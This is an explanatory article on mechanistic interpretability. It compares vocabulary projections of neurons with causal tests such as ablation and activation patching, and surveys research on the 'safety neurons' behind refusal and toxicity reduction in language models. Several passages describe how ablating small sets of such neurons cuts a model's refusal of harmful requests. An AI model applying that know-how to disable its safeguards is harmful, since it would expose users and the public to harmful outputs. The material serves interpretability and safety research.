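# When causally important components have meaningless vocabulary projections

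## Neurons, the residual stream and projection onto the vocabulary

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by taking its internal computation apart. Researchers commonly study a part of a language model in two ways: they change it to see how the model's behavior changes, and they work out which words it makes more likely. For safety behaviors, such as refusing a harmful request, the two measurements can disagree badly. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) copied the activity of about 5% of the neurons from a safety-trained model into a version without that training. This recovered roughly 90% of the safety performance, yet the words that the leading neurons promote had nothing to do with safety.

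### How a transformer computes a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work on this subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a text, the model outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program running the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

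Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token of the text (768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. The residual stream at each token position is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. An addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another.

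A layer has two blocks. The first contains the attention heads, which move information between token positions. Each head computes how much every earlier position matters to the current one, then adds a transformed mixture of information from those positions to the current position's stream. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs are added together. The second block is the feed-forward layer, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes each position separately. It contains about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and most of the puzzle about safety neurons concerns this block.

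An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of this block. It has input weights $k_i$, which set how active it is, and an output vector $w_i$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that activity. If $h$ is the vector arriving from the stream, the neuron's activation is $a_i = f(h \cdot k_i)$, where $f$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Leaving out constant bias terms, the whole layer is a sum over its neurons:

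$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i f(h \cdot k_i)\, w_i = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

A neuron's output vector is fixed once training ends, and only its activation depends on the text. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 of these vectors, 3,072 in each of 12 layers. Newer models, including the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models that Chen and colleagues studied, compute the activation as the product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate. The layer's output is still a sum of output vectors weighted by their activations, but a gated activation can be substantially negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector.

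Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave this sum an influential interpretation in which each neuron is a memory cell. The input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the output vector is the value the cell returns when the key matches. This is why some papers call the output vector a "value vector". The view is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, starts from the same sum with the bias terms put back.

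A component is any part of the network that researchers can intervene on separately, such as a neuron or an attention head. A direction in the residual stream also counts as a component, even though no single unit of the network corresponds to it.

### The projection formulas

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized stream. Nothing in the arithmetic confines $W_U$ to that job. Any vector as long as the stream will produce a score for every token, and researchers use this in two ways. For a fixed weight vector $w$, such as a neuron's output vector, they compute

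$$z = W_U w$$

and for a state $h$ of the stream at some intermediate layer they compute

$$z = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

The first formula gives a component's vocabulary projection, and the highest-scoring tokens are its top tokens. This formula uses only weights, so it requires no input text. The second formula is the logit lens. Its result varies with the text and the token position because $h$ does.

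Normalization appears in only one of the formulas because of how it works. It usually subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division is a fixed operation, which an analyst can fold into the neighboring weights. The division scales all the entries by the same factor, so it cannot change the order of a neuron's top tokens.

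A toy model illustrates both formulas. It has a vocabulary of three tokens, a two-dimensional stream and no normalization. The state is $h = (3, 1)$. A neuron in the last layer has input weights $k = (1, -1)$ and output vector $w = (1, 3)$. The dot product of $h$ and $k$ is 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The neuron therefore adds $2w = (2, 6)$ to the stream, which becomes $(5, 7)$.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Projection of $w$ | Logit before | Logit after |
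|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| cake | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| the | (1, −1) | −2 | 2 | −2 |

The neuron's top token is "cake". Its activation was 2, so every logit moved by exactly twice its projection score. But a neuron can promote "cake" quite strongly in a model that still outputs "sorry". Here, the logit lens gives "sorry" both before and after the neuron's update, and the probability of "sorry" falls only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

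*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same separation in general terms. When a neuron adds $a_i w_i$ to the stream, it multiplies the unnormalized probability of token $t$ by $\exp(a_i\, u_t \cdot w_i)$, where $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Vocabulary projection captures the dot product $u_t \cdot w_i$, a static score that is the same for every input. The activation $a_i$ is a dynamic coefficient that depends on the input but is the same for every token.

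The logit lens is the older of the two as a named technique. A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 after decoding GPT-2's intermediate states with the unembedding matrix and finding that the resulting predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what the method leaves out. The model's real logits come from the state at layer $\ell$ plus all the updates that later layers will add:

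$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big)$$

Here $F_{\ell'}$ is the update from layer $\ell'$. The logit lens sets the sum of these updates to zero, which treats the current hidden state as if it were the final one. This worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable on several later models.

### Why researchers expected readable results

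There is reason to expect vocabulary projections to be informative, because the model computes its own output by multiplying the stream by $W_U$, and every component adds to that stream. A neuron that adds a multiple of some token's row of $W_U$ can therefore directly raise that token's logit. The case is strongest for neurons in the last MLP layer, whose effect on the logits, as Elhage and colleagues note, is a simple linear function of their activations. Earlier neurons make the same kind of direct contribution, but what they add also affects the computations of later layers. The method also assumes that intermediate layers represent things in the form that $W_U$ decodes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists this assumption as the method's main limitation.

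The first systematic evidence on neurons was mixed. In the key-value memory paper, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. To test the output side, the researchers projected each output vector onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the token that followed the neuron's strongest fragment. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. Geva and colleagues say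 that the projection "naïvely" assumes that all layers share one space.

An exact match on the next token is a severe test, however, because a neuron could promote a whole family of related words without ranking the right one first. In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues looked for such families. Annotators examined the top 30 tokens of each sampled neuron, and a pattern counted if at least four tokens shared it. Some neurons had strikingly coherent top tokens. One in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted "which", "whose", "whom" and "where".

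Such examples prove little on their own, because even a random vector has top tokens and people are good at finding themes in word lists. The paper therefore compared real output vectors with random vectors of similar statistics. In the Wikipedia model, annotators linked 55.1% of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The gap was proportionally wider for themes based on meaning rather than grammar, which covered 24.9% of the GPT-2 tokens and 4% of the tokens for random vectors.

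This is good evidence that projection recovers something real, but weaker evidence that it explains a typical neuron, since nearly two-thirds of the GPT-2 tokens fitted no concept. The authors think their figures are underestimates. Annotators spent 8.5 minutes on each vector, without any context, and many of the tokens were rare words or fragments of words.

The same paper used projection to choose neurons for an intervention. The authors spent less than five minutes looking through neurons' top tokens for coherent, positive themes (such as "safe" and "thank"), and picked ten neurons. They then forced the activations of these neurons to a high value while GPT-2 completed 1,225 prompts known for drawing out extremely toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error)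 rising from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten neurons that an automated toxicity rater helped to select lowered the share of toxic completions only to 52.7%.

Here the neurons' top tokens matched their causal effect, which understandably encouraged people to read neurons by their top tokens. But Geva and colleagues started from neurons with readable top tokens and found that some could change behavior. Their result doesn't show how many of the neurons behind an existing safety behavior have readable top tokens, which is what an auditor needs to know.

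### Ablation and activation patching

To answer that question, researchers need to find the neurons without looking at their vocabulary projections, and they have two standard interventions for this. The first, ablation, removes a component's contribution, typically by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, while the rest of the model runs as usual. The researcher then measures how much the model's behavior changes.

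Activation patching replaces a component's activation with a value saved from another run, and the researcher again measures the change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) focuses on values saved from a run on a different input, whereas Chen and colleagues took theirs from a different model. Researchers use the terms loosely. For example, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as a type of ablation, while noting that "ablation" normally suggests deletion.

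In both interventions, the later layers respond to the change before the behavior is measured. A vocabulary projection multiplies fixed weights without running any text through the model. In their comparison of methods, Zhang and colleagues therefore rate the causal evidence from interventions as strong and classify vocabulary projection as correlational.

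## Safety neurons whose top tokens have nothing to do with safety

Chen and colleagues studied what safety training changes inside a model. They started with base versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about seven billion parameters and trained only to predict text. They fine-tuned each base model on about 110,000 conversations between people and AI assistants, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to turn the fine-tuned model into an aligned one. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Here it used about 42,500 pairs, making the less harmful response in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

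The researchers used (IA)³ for both rounds of training. This method leaves the original weights unchanged and learns one scaling factor for the activation of each MLP neuron. In the Llama model, that comes to 352,256 scaling factors, or 0.005% of the parameters. Every neuron therefore keeps the same output vector, and the same projection, through all three stages. Using (IA)³ also limits what the study could discover, because the stages differ only in how strongly the MLP neurons fire. Copying the activations of every MLP neuron would turn one stage into another. Safety training therefore had to work through these neurons, and the open question was how few of them would be enough.

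### Finding the neurons

To rank the neurons, Chen and colleagues had the fine-tuned model respond to 200 prompts. They ran the aligned model over the same responses and compared how active each neuron was in the two models, which gave them around 40,000 readings per neuron. A neuron's change score is the root-mean-square difference over the $N$ generated tokens:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(a_i^{\mathrm{tuned}}(n) - a_i^{\mathrm{aligned}}(n)\big)^2}$$

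Most neurons hardly change. In Llama 2, only 876 of about 341,000 scored above 0.1.

A high score means that a neuron behaves differently after alignment, but the difference might not affect safety. To test whether it does, the researchers needed a form of activation patching that works on whole responses, since the harm in a response usually emerges over many tokens. Their version, dynamic activation patching, patches the model again for each new token. They ran the aligned model on the text so far and saved the activations of the chosen neurons. They then ran the less safe model on the same text, replacing those neurons' activations with the saved ones, and took the next token it predicted. They added that token to the text and repeated the process.

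A separate model gave each finished response a cost, with lower numbers for safer text. A refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6, and a list of pranks to play on someone senile scored 23.4. The causal effect of a set of neurons is the share of the safety gain that patching them recovers:

$$C = \frac{\mathrm{cost}_{\mathrm{unpatched}} - \mathrm{cost}_{\mathrm{patched}}}{\mathrm{cost}_{\mathrm{unpatched}} - \mathrm{cost}_{\mathrm{aligned}}}$$

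Patching the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores recovered over 90% of the gain on several collections of harmful requests. These neurons make up 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. On one of the collections, BeaverTails, the patched fine-tuned Llama model averaged a score of −12.0, compared with −14.0 for Meta's safety-trained chat version of Llama 2.

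An equal number of randomly chosen neurons had far less effect, as did neurons further down the ranking. When the researchers patched successive bands of 20,000 neurons, the effect shrank quickly as the change scores fell. The ranking is also stable, since five training runs with different random seeds produced sets of safety neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

### The top tokens

Chen and colleagues then projected the output vectors of ten of the highest-ranked neurons in Llama 2 onto the vocabulary. None of the ten lists contained anything they considered related to safety. Five of them give the flavor:

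| Layer | Some of the top tokens | Theme named by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Sug, sugar, mouth, flesh | food |
| 30 | and, this, with, vs, which | conjunctions |
| 30 | closing brackets, some attached to the end of a code comment | closing brackets |
| 29 | Food, Guard, Farm, Ali, Break | none |
| 26 | wa, ales, sin, MainActivity, oblig | none |

Some of these neurons have readable top tokens, but knowing that a neuron promotes closing brackets doesn't help explain why a model refuses to help with a crime. Other neurons have top tokens that are close to gibberish, mixing fragments of words from several languages with programming terms.

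The result is more striking because most of the ten neurons sit in layers 26 to 30 of Llama 2's 32 layers. The usual explanation for a strange projection is that later layers transform what the neuron has written. Few layers remain to do that here, so the explanation is weaker than it would be for neurons in the middle of the network.

The researchers suspect that the mechanism behind general safety training is more complex than the one behind reducing toxic language, and they leave studying it to future work. They list as a limitation that they identified "which neurons affect model safety but not how they exert this influence".

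### A set of 20,000 and a sample of ten

The two findings together don't quite show that the neurons that cause safe behavior have unreadable projections. The causal result comes from about 20,000 neurons acting together, while the projections cover ten neurons read one at a time, or 0.05% of the set. Even if the ten were a random sample and none had a safety-related list of top tokens, 26% of the set, or more than 5,000 neurons, could still have one at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample also wasn't random, since the ten came from the top of the ranking, where neurons may be unusual in other ways as well.

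No one measured what each of the ten neurons does by itself, either. If all 20,000 neurons contributed equally, each would supply about 0.005% of the safety gain. The contributions are probably very uneven, with some neurons doing a lot and others little or nothing. The experiment can't show which neurons matter, because a set can recover 90% of the gain even if thousands of its neurons do nothing.

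The change score doesn't reliably indicate how much an individual neuron matters. It depends only on activations and ignores the output vector, so a neuron that changes a lot but writes a very short vector would rank high and barely affect the stream. The tests on successive bands show that the score tracks causal effect for groups of 20,000 neurons, but they don't show whether the top-ranked neuron matters more than the one ranked ten-thousandth. The choice of tokens for the comparison also matters. When the researchers selected neurons using activations at the last token of the prompt, patching them into the fine-tuned Llama model worked almost as well on BeaverTails as before (−11.3 against −12.0), but in the base model most of the effect disappeared (−1.8 against −7.2).

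Another difficulty with dynamic patching is that the saved activations come from a complete run of the aligned model, so they reflect all the earlier computation in that run, including changes in neurons outside the chosen set. A neuron in layer 29 may fire differently after alignment only because something in layer 12 detected a harmful request and passed the result along. Copying the layer 29 neuron's activation into another model copies that result too. Some of the 20,000 neurons could therefore be passing on results that other components computed, and we would have little reason to expect safety words in their top tokens.

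Safety neurons can also affect helpfulness. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with models trained to be helpful, and found that the rankings of helpfulness neurons and safety neurons were strongly correlated. They then copied the activations of around 15,000 neurons that appeared in both sets from a helpful Llama model into a safe one. Helpfulness rose by 9.3 points on the scoring model's scale, and the cost score (higher means less safe) rose by 9.7. Copying in the other direction made responses safer and less helpful. Since these neurons contribute to both behaviors, at different levels of activation, they are not obviously specific to either, and a neuron's fixed list of top tokens can't show which behavior it is contributing to at a given moment.

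The researchers also tested whether the safety neurons carry information about safety that other neurons lack. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from activations at the end of the prompt, whether the model was about to produce a harmful response. Averaged over four collections of prompts, the classifier was right 79.4% of the time with 1,500 safety neurons and 78.8% of the time with 1,500 random neurons from the same layers. The random neurons did slightly better on three of the four collections. The safety neurons had a clearer lead when the classifier could use only 150 neurons (77.8% against 75.0%). Information about an upcoming harmful response is evidently available throughout the network, so training a classifier on a group of neurons can't establish that the group is special. This doesn't weaken the patching result, where random neurons did much worse than safety neurons.

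Chen and colleagues don't compare the ten lists of top tokens with lists from neurons outside the set, so we can't tell whether safety neurons are any harder to interpret than ordinary ones. They may well not be, since most of the top tokens in Geva and colleagues' GPT-2 sample also fitted no concept. Ten neurons drawn from anywhere in a model might give lists about as odd as these.

The table is evidence against one simple account of refusal, in which alignment mostly amplifies neurons that write words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Such neurons should show large changes late in the network, where these ten are.

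### Toxicity, where some neurons are readable

Toxic language should be the easiest case for vocabulary projection, because it consists largely of particular words. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 less toxic and found neurons whose top tokens are offensive. They concluded that DPO leaves these neurons' weights largely unchanged and reduces toxicity by dampening their activations. On this account, projection works as hoped, because the neurons that matter for toxicity are ones that promote swear words.

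Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the effect this explains. For GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, they trained a linear probe, a direction in the residual stream that separates toxic from harmless text, with over 91% accuracy. They then selected two sets of toxic neurons. One contained every neuron with at least one word among its ten top tokens that GPT-4o judged toxic. The other contained the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with the probe. For each set, they changed the neurons' activations in the original model to their average values after DPO, then had the model complete about 1,200 prompts known for eliciting toxic text.

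Only 59 neurons in GPT-2, 14 in Mistral, 7 in Llama and 3 in Gemma have toxic top tokens. Patching them produced 19.7% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, but only 0.6% in Mistral, 2.0% in Llama and 0.4% in Gemma. Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity produced somewhat more: 23.9% in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Lee and colleagues had studied only GPT-2, where neurons with toxic top tokens account for the largest share of the reduction.

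*Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, an earlier workshop version of the work, attributes 4.9% of the reduction to dampened toxic neurons. That figure comes from summing neurons' contributions along the probe rather than from patching, so it isn't directly comparable with patching results.

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at how much each neuron contributes along the probe. If $\hat t$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, neuron $i$ contributes $a_i\,(w_i \cdot \hat t)$. DPO hardly alters the output vectors, whose cosine similarity before and after training is 0.99, so nearly all the change comes from the activation:

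$$\text{reduction in toxicity} \approx \big(a_i^{\mathrm{before}} - a_i^{\mathrm{after}}\big)\,(w_i \cdot \hat t)$$

A neuron can lower toxicity by this measure in two ways. If its output vector points toward toxicity, its activation has to fall. If the vector points away from toxicity, the activation has to rise. Either kind of neuron can start with a positive or a negative activation, and this gives four groups. Together they contain 52% to 58% of all the MLP neurons, depending on the model. Patching all four groups brought toxicity close to the level that DPO achieves, or below it:

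| Toxicity score (lower is better) | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Neurons with toxic top tokens patched | 0.479 | 0.491 | 0.487 | 0.505 |
| 256 most toxicity-aligned neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

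The four groups recover about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma. In GPT-2 and Mistral they exceed it, at 121% and 117%. A search for toxic top tokens would miss almost all of the neurons in these groups. In Llama, the groups contain 239,460 neurons, but only seven neurons in the whole model have a toxic word among their top ten tokens.

This result is less surprising than it first appears because of how Yang and colleagues chose the groups. They included every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO and left out every neuron whose contribution rose. A set with all the helpful changes and none of the harmful ones should do well, which is probably why it can beat DPO. The quality of the models' output also fell slightly. Llama's score for matching the wording of Wikipedia sentences, for instance, fell from 0.225 to 0.207, whereas DPO left it at 0.221. The selection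 of neurons doesn't undermine the low scores for the readable neurons, which are the more important finding for anyone who hopes to explain alignment through top tokens.

The individual patching steps in Llama suggest that single neurons predict the total effect poorly. The researchers first patched the roughly 61,000 neurons that point toward toxicity and have positive activations, the group that Lee and colleagues' explanation is about. Toxicity fell only to 0.488, the same score as for the 256 most aligned neurons. Adding the other groups one at a time lowered it to 0.465, 0.391 and 0.278. The groups are nearly equal in size and contribute similar amounts along the probe, yet the last one added made the largest difference, so their effects don't seem to simply add up. The groups were patched in only one order, so the results don't show how much each later group would lower toxicity alone.

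In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity without using activations from the DPO model. They chose the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe, in either direction, and shifted each activation by just 1% of its value, down for neurons pointing toward toxicity and up for those pointing away from it, with the signs reversed where activations were negative. This lowered toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, matching or beating DPO in every model, though quality again fell somewhat. They also got much of the effect without a probe, using the average embedding of five swear words minus the average for five friendly words such as "hello" and "peace" as the direction.

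The direction that controls toxicity is quite readable in this case. The probes' top tokens are mostly obscenities, although Llama's list also contains unrelated fragments. But the neurons that push the residual stream along that direction have top tokens with no clear theme, because each neuron is only slightly aligned with or against the direction, and such a slight alignment rarely determines the top tokens.

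Some of the neurons also look harmless because people read only the top of the token list and not the bottom. When the researchers reversed the sign of the output vectors that pointed most strongly away from toxicity, several had swear words as their top tokens. In all four models, they found neurons that suppress obscenities when their activation is positive and promote them when it is negative. Around half of all neurons in the three newer models, and 87% in GPT-2 Medium, have negative activations on average. Chen and colleagues published only the top tokens of their ten safety neurons, so some of those neurons could also promote obscenities when their activation is negative.

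Readable neurons are still useful for steering a model, as Geva and colleagues showed by intervening on GPT-2, even if alignment training hardly relies on them. But an explanation of what DPO did has to describe the changes DPO made, and those are spread thinly over most of the network.

The probe is also limited because it treats toxicity as a single direction, while insults, slurs and threats might each have their own. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with three directions and found that one neuron could be toxic along one of them and anti-toxic along another. Neurons then no longer divide neatly into four groups.

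### Later searches for safety neurons

Newer studies have looked for safety neurons in other models and with other methods. They all find that changing a small part of a network can greatly change how often it refuses, but they differ on which part, partly because they use the word "neuron" for different things.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety neuron by the effect of removing it. It finds that such neurons make up under 1% of the parameters and lie mostly in the attention heads, which Chen and colleagues' search didn't cover. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also looks at attention. It defines a neuron as a row or column of one of the matrices inside a head, and counts it as a safety neuron in a given language if removing it greatly changes the model's output for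 harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. Removing the whole set from Qwen3-8B raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, averaged over languages, from 15.6% to 41.5%. Removing equally many random neurons gave 15.4%.

Many of these attention neurons have no top tokens, because they have no output vector to project onto the vocabulary. A row of a query or key matrix only helps determine which earlier positions a head draws on, and writes nothing to the residual stream. An auditor who read the top tokens of every MLP neuron in a model would still learn nothing about these components.

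In contrast, Zhao, Ke and Huang (2026), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, translate the knowledge in MLP neurons into tables of keywords that people can understand. They find that harmful prompts activate knowledge related to rejection, and benign prompts activate knowledge related to going along with the request. This result and Chen and colleagues' seemingly opposite one can both be true, because Zhao, Ke and Huang describe what a model activates in response to a type of prompt, while Chen and colleagues' lists describe single neurons, regardless of the prompt or of what other neurons are writing at the same time.

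*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares methods for choosing neurons by intervening on the rows of weights each method selects. Attribution methods, which trace a model's output back through the network and assign each part a share of the credit, were 100 to 10,000 times more accurate at identifying the neurons a model can do without than methods based on activation size, weight size or chance. Chen and colleagues' change score is not among these baselines as described, because it compares activations between two models. But it also relies on activations alone, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about the order in which they rank neurons.

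In the same study, two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, had only a small fraction of their top-ranked rows in common. Yet editing either selection was enough to make a model refuse, while editing random rows from the same layers was not. Apparently, many different sets of neurons can produce refusal. If so, the top tokens of any one set, readable or not, describe only one of several possible routes to refusal, which may not be the one the model normally takes.

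The best evidence on individual neurons comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined ten such models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They started with about a million candidate neurons per model and used linear probes to select those whose activations differed most between harmful requests the model had refused and safe ones it had answered. They then tested up to 500 of these per round, one at a time, by replacing the neuron's activation with its average on safe requests and measuring how much this lowered the probability that the response would open with a typical refusal. A neuron passed only if its effect was significantly larger than that of a control group of 300 other neurons.

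In most searches of this kind, other neurons can take over when one stops working. To deal with this, they held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages after each round and searched again. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first round found 76 neurons, the second another 22 and the third 7 more. Across the ten models, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the final total.

Each model had only 48 to 130 of these neurons. Ablating them together reduced refusals of held-out harmful text requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. On a separate set of harmful requests, with and without images, refusals fell by an average of 43 points, ranging from 8 to 87 across models. Most models kept nearly all of their general ability.

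Breaking a behavior can take far fewer components than installing it, so the contrast with Chen and colleagues' 20,000 neurons is less of a contradiction than it looks. Li and colleagues also found that the neurons' role varies between models. Ablating them changed the decision to refuse in some models, but in Qwen3.5-9B it mostly removed the stock phrases. On one set of requests, the number of responses containing a standard refusal phrase fell about eleven times as much as the number that a judge model classified as refusals. If projection works for any safety neurons, the top tokens should be easiest to recognize for neurons that control the wording of a refusal.

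Nobody can check this from the published results. Chen and colleagues projected their neurons but didn't measure their individual effects. Li and colleagues did measure individual effects, but they didn't report any projections. The missing experiment would take little work. Many of the confirmed neurons are gates in the middle layers, and each gate belongs to an MLP neuron with its own output vector. A researcher could project these vectors, mix the resulting token lists with lists from the control neurons, and ask annotators who don't know which is which to look for anything related to refusal. Li and colleagues have chosen not to release the neurons' locations, to avoid helping people disable a model's safeguards, so anyone else would have to repeat the search first.

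## What makes a component causally important

Li and colleagues counted a neuron as important if fixing its activation at an average value made the model less likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues counted a set of neurons as important if copying their activations into a less safe model made its responses safer. Both tests are causal, but they measure different effects, so a component can pass one and fail the other.

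### Four choices behind every score

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define the importance of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

$$s(S, x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $M$ is a number that summarizes its output. To compute the second term, the researcher replaces the activations of $S$ with reference values $\tilde h_S$ and runs the rest of the model normally. The score therefore depends on four choices: the behavior that $M$ measures, the inputs, the intervention (which components the researcher changes, and in which model) and the baseline (the reference values).

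For refusal, $M$ could be the probability that the response opens with "sorry", or a judge's verdict on the whole response. These two measures can give very different results. In Qwen3.5-9B, ablating Li and colleagues' neurons mostly removed the stock phrases but left the refusals in place.

A component's causal importance can vary even between similar inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) computed exact scores for the connections between components in the smallest GPT-2 on a standard test task called indirect object identification. In this task, the model completes a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the name that has appeared only once. Although all the prompts came from the same generator, a connection's score varied strongly from one prompt to the next. The paper concludes that a component's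 causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". Researchers usually publish averages over many prompts, and an average for refusal could hide a neuron that matters a great deal for requests about weapons but not at all for requests about fraud.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is necessary for a behavior if ablating it breaks the behavior, and sufficient if it can produce the behavior without help from the other candidates. It is specific if changing it affects little else. Barez and colleagues turn each property into a score. Necessity is the share of the model's performance that disappears when the researcher ablates $S$. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher sets everything outside $S$ to reference values. Specificity compares the average effect on the target behavior, $e_0$, with the average effects $e_1, \dots,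 e_n$ on a list of $n$ control behaviors:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|e_0|}{|e_0| + |e_1| + \dots + |e_n|}$$

If ablating a neuron lowers the refusal rate by 30 points, arithmetic accuracy by 10 points and nothing else on the list, its specificity is 0.75. A different list could give a different figure. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing necessity and sufficiency with results for random sets of components of the same size, since removing enough of any network will impair some behavior.

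Chen and colleagues' patching is a lenient test of sufficiency because everything outside the 20,000 patched neurons kept running normally in the less safe model. That model could already write a polite refusal, so the patch only had to trigger one. Li and colleagues' ablations test necessity. Researchers seldom find a small set of components that is both necessary and sufficient. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (connected components that together carry out a task) typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behavior.

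Showing that a component is necessary for a behavior reveals little about what the component does. Unplugging a computer's power supply stops a spreadsheet from calculating, but the power supply doesn't calculate anything. A specificity test would rule out the power supply, because every other program stops too, but it wouldn't rule out a printer's own adapter. Unplugging the adapter stops only the printing, so it is both necessary for printing and specific to it, yet it has no influence on what appears on the page. A language model could contain something similar, such as a neuron that adds the same amount to the residual stream on every input, which a later refusal component needs in order to work.

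Patching between inputs rules out the adapter, because it delivers the same voltage for every page, so copying its state from one print job to another changes nothing. The data cable doesn't compute anything either, but it carries a different signal for each page, so swapping those signals would change what the printer prints.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) distinguishes the total, direct and indirect effects that changing a component has on the output. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream can change too. The direct effect is the change in the output when the researcher holds all other components at their original values. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the component keeps its original value but later components take the values they would have had after the intervention.

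Suppose component A has an activation of $a = 2$ on a harmful request and adds $3a = 6$ to the refusal logit. A later component, B, reads A's activation and adds $5 - 2a = 1$. Component C adds 3, and no later component depends on it. The refusal logit is 6 + 1 + 3 = 10. Setting A to zero removes its 6, but B's contribution rises from 1 to 5, so the logit falls only to 8.

| Component set to zero | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
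|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| C | −3 | 0 | −3 |

A has twice the direct effect of C, but ablation ranks C first. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the example is linear, but they may not add up in a real model.

McGrath and colleagues show that multiplying a layer's output by the unembedding matrix, with the normalization held fixed, approximates the layer's direct effect, whereas ablation measures its total effect. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same component without either being wrong. In the early layers of the model they studied, ablation had large total effects, but there was almost no direct effect for the unembedding to measure.

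### The choice of baseline

Researchers usually ablate a component by replacing its activation with zero, with its average over a set of reference inputs, or with its value on a randomly chosen reference input (resampling ablation). Each of these can put a different component at the top of a ranking. Imagine three components in a model whose reference inputs are half harmful and half harmless:

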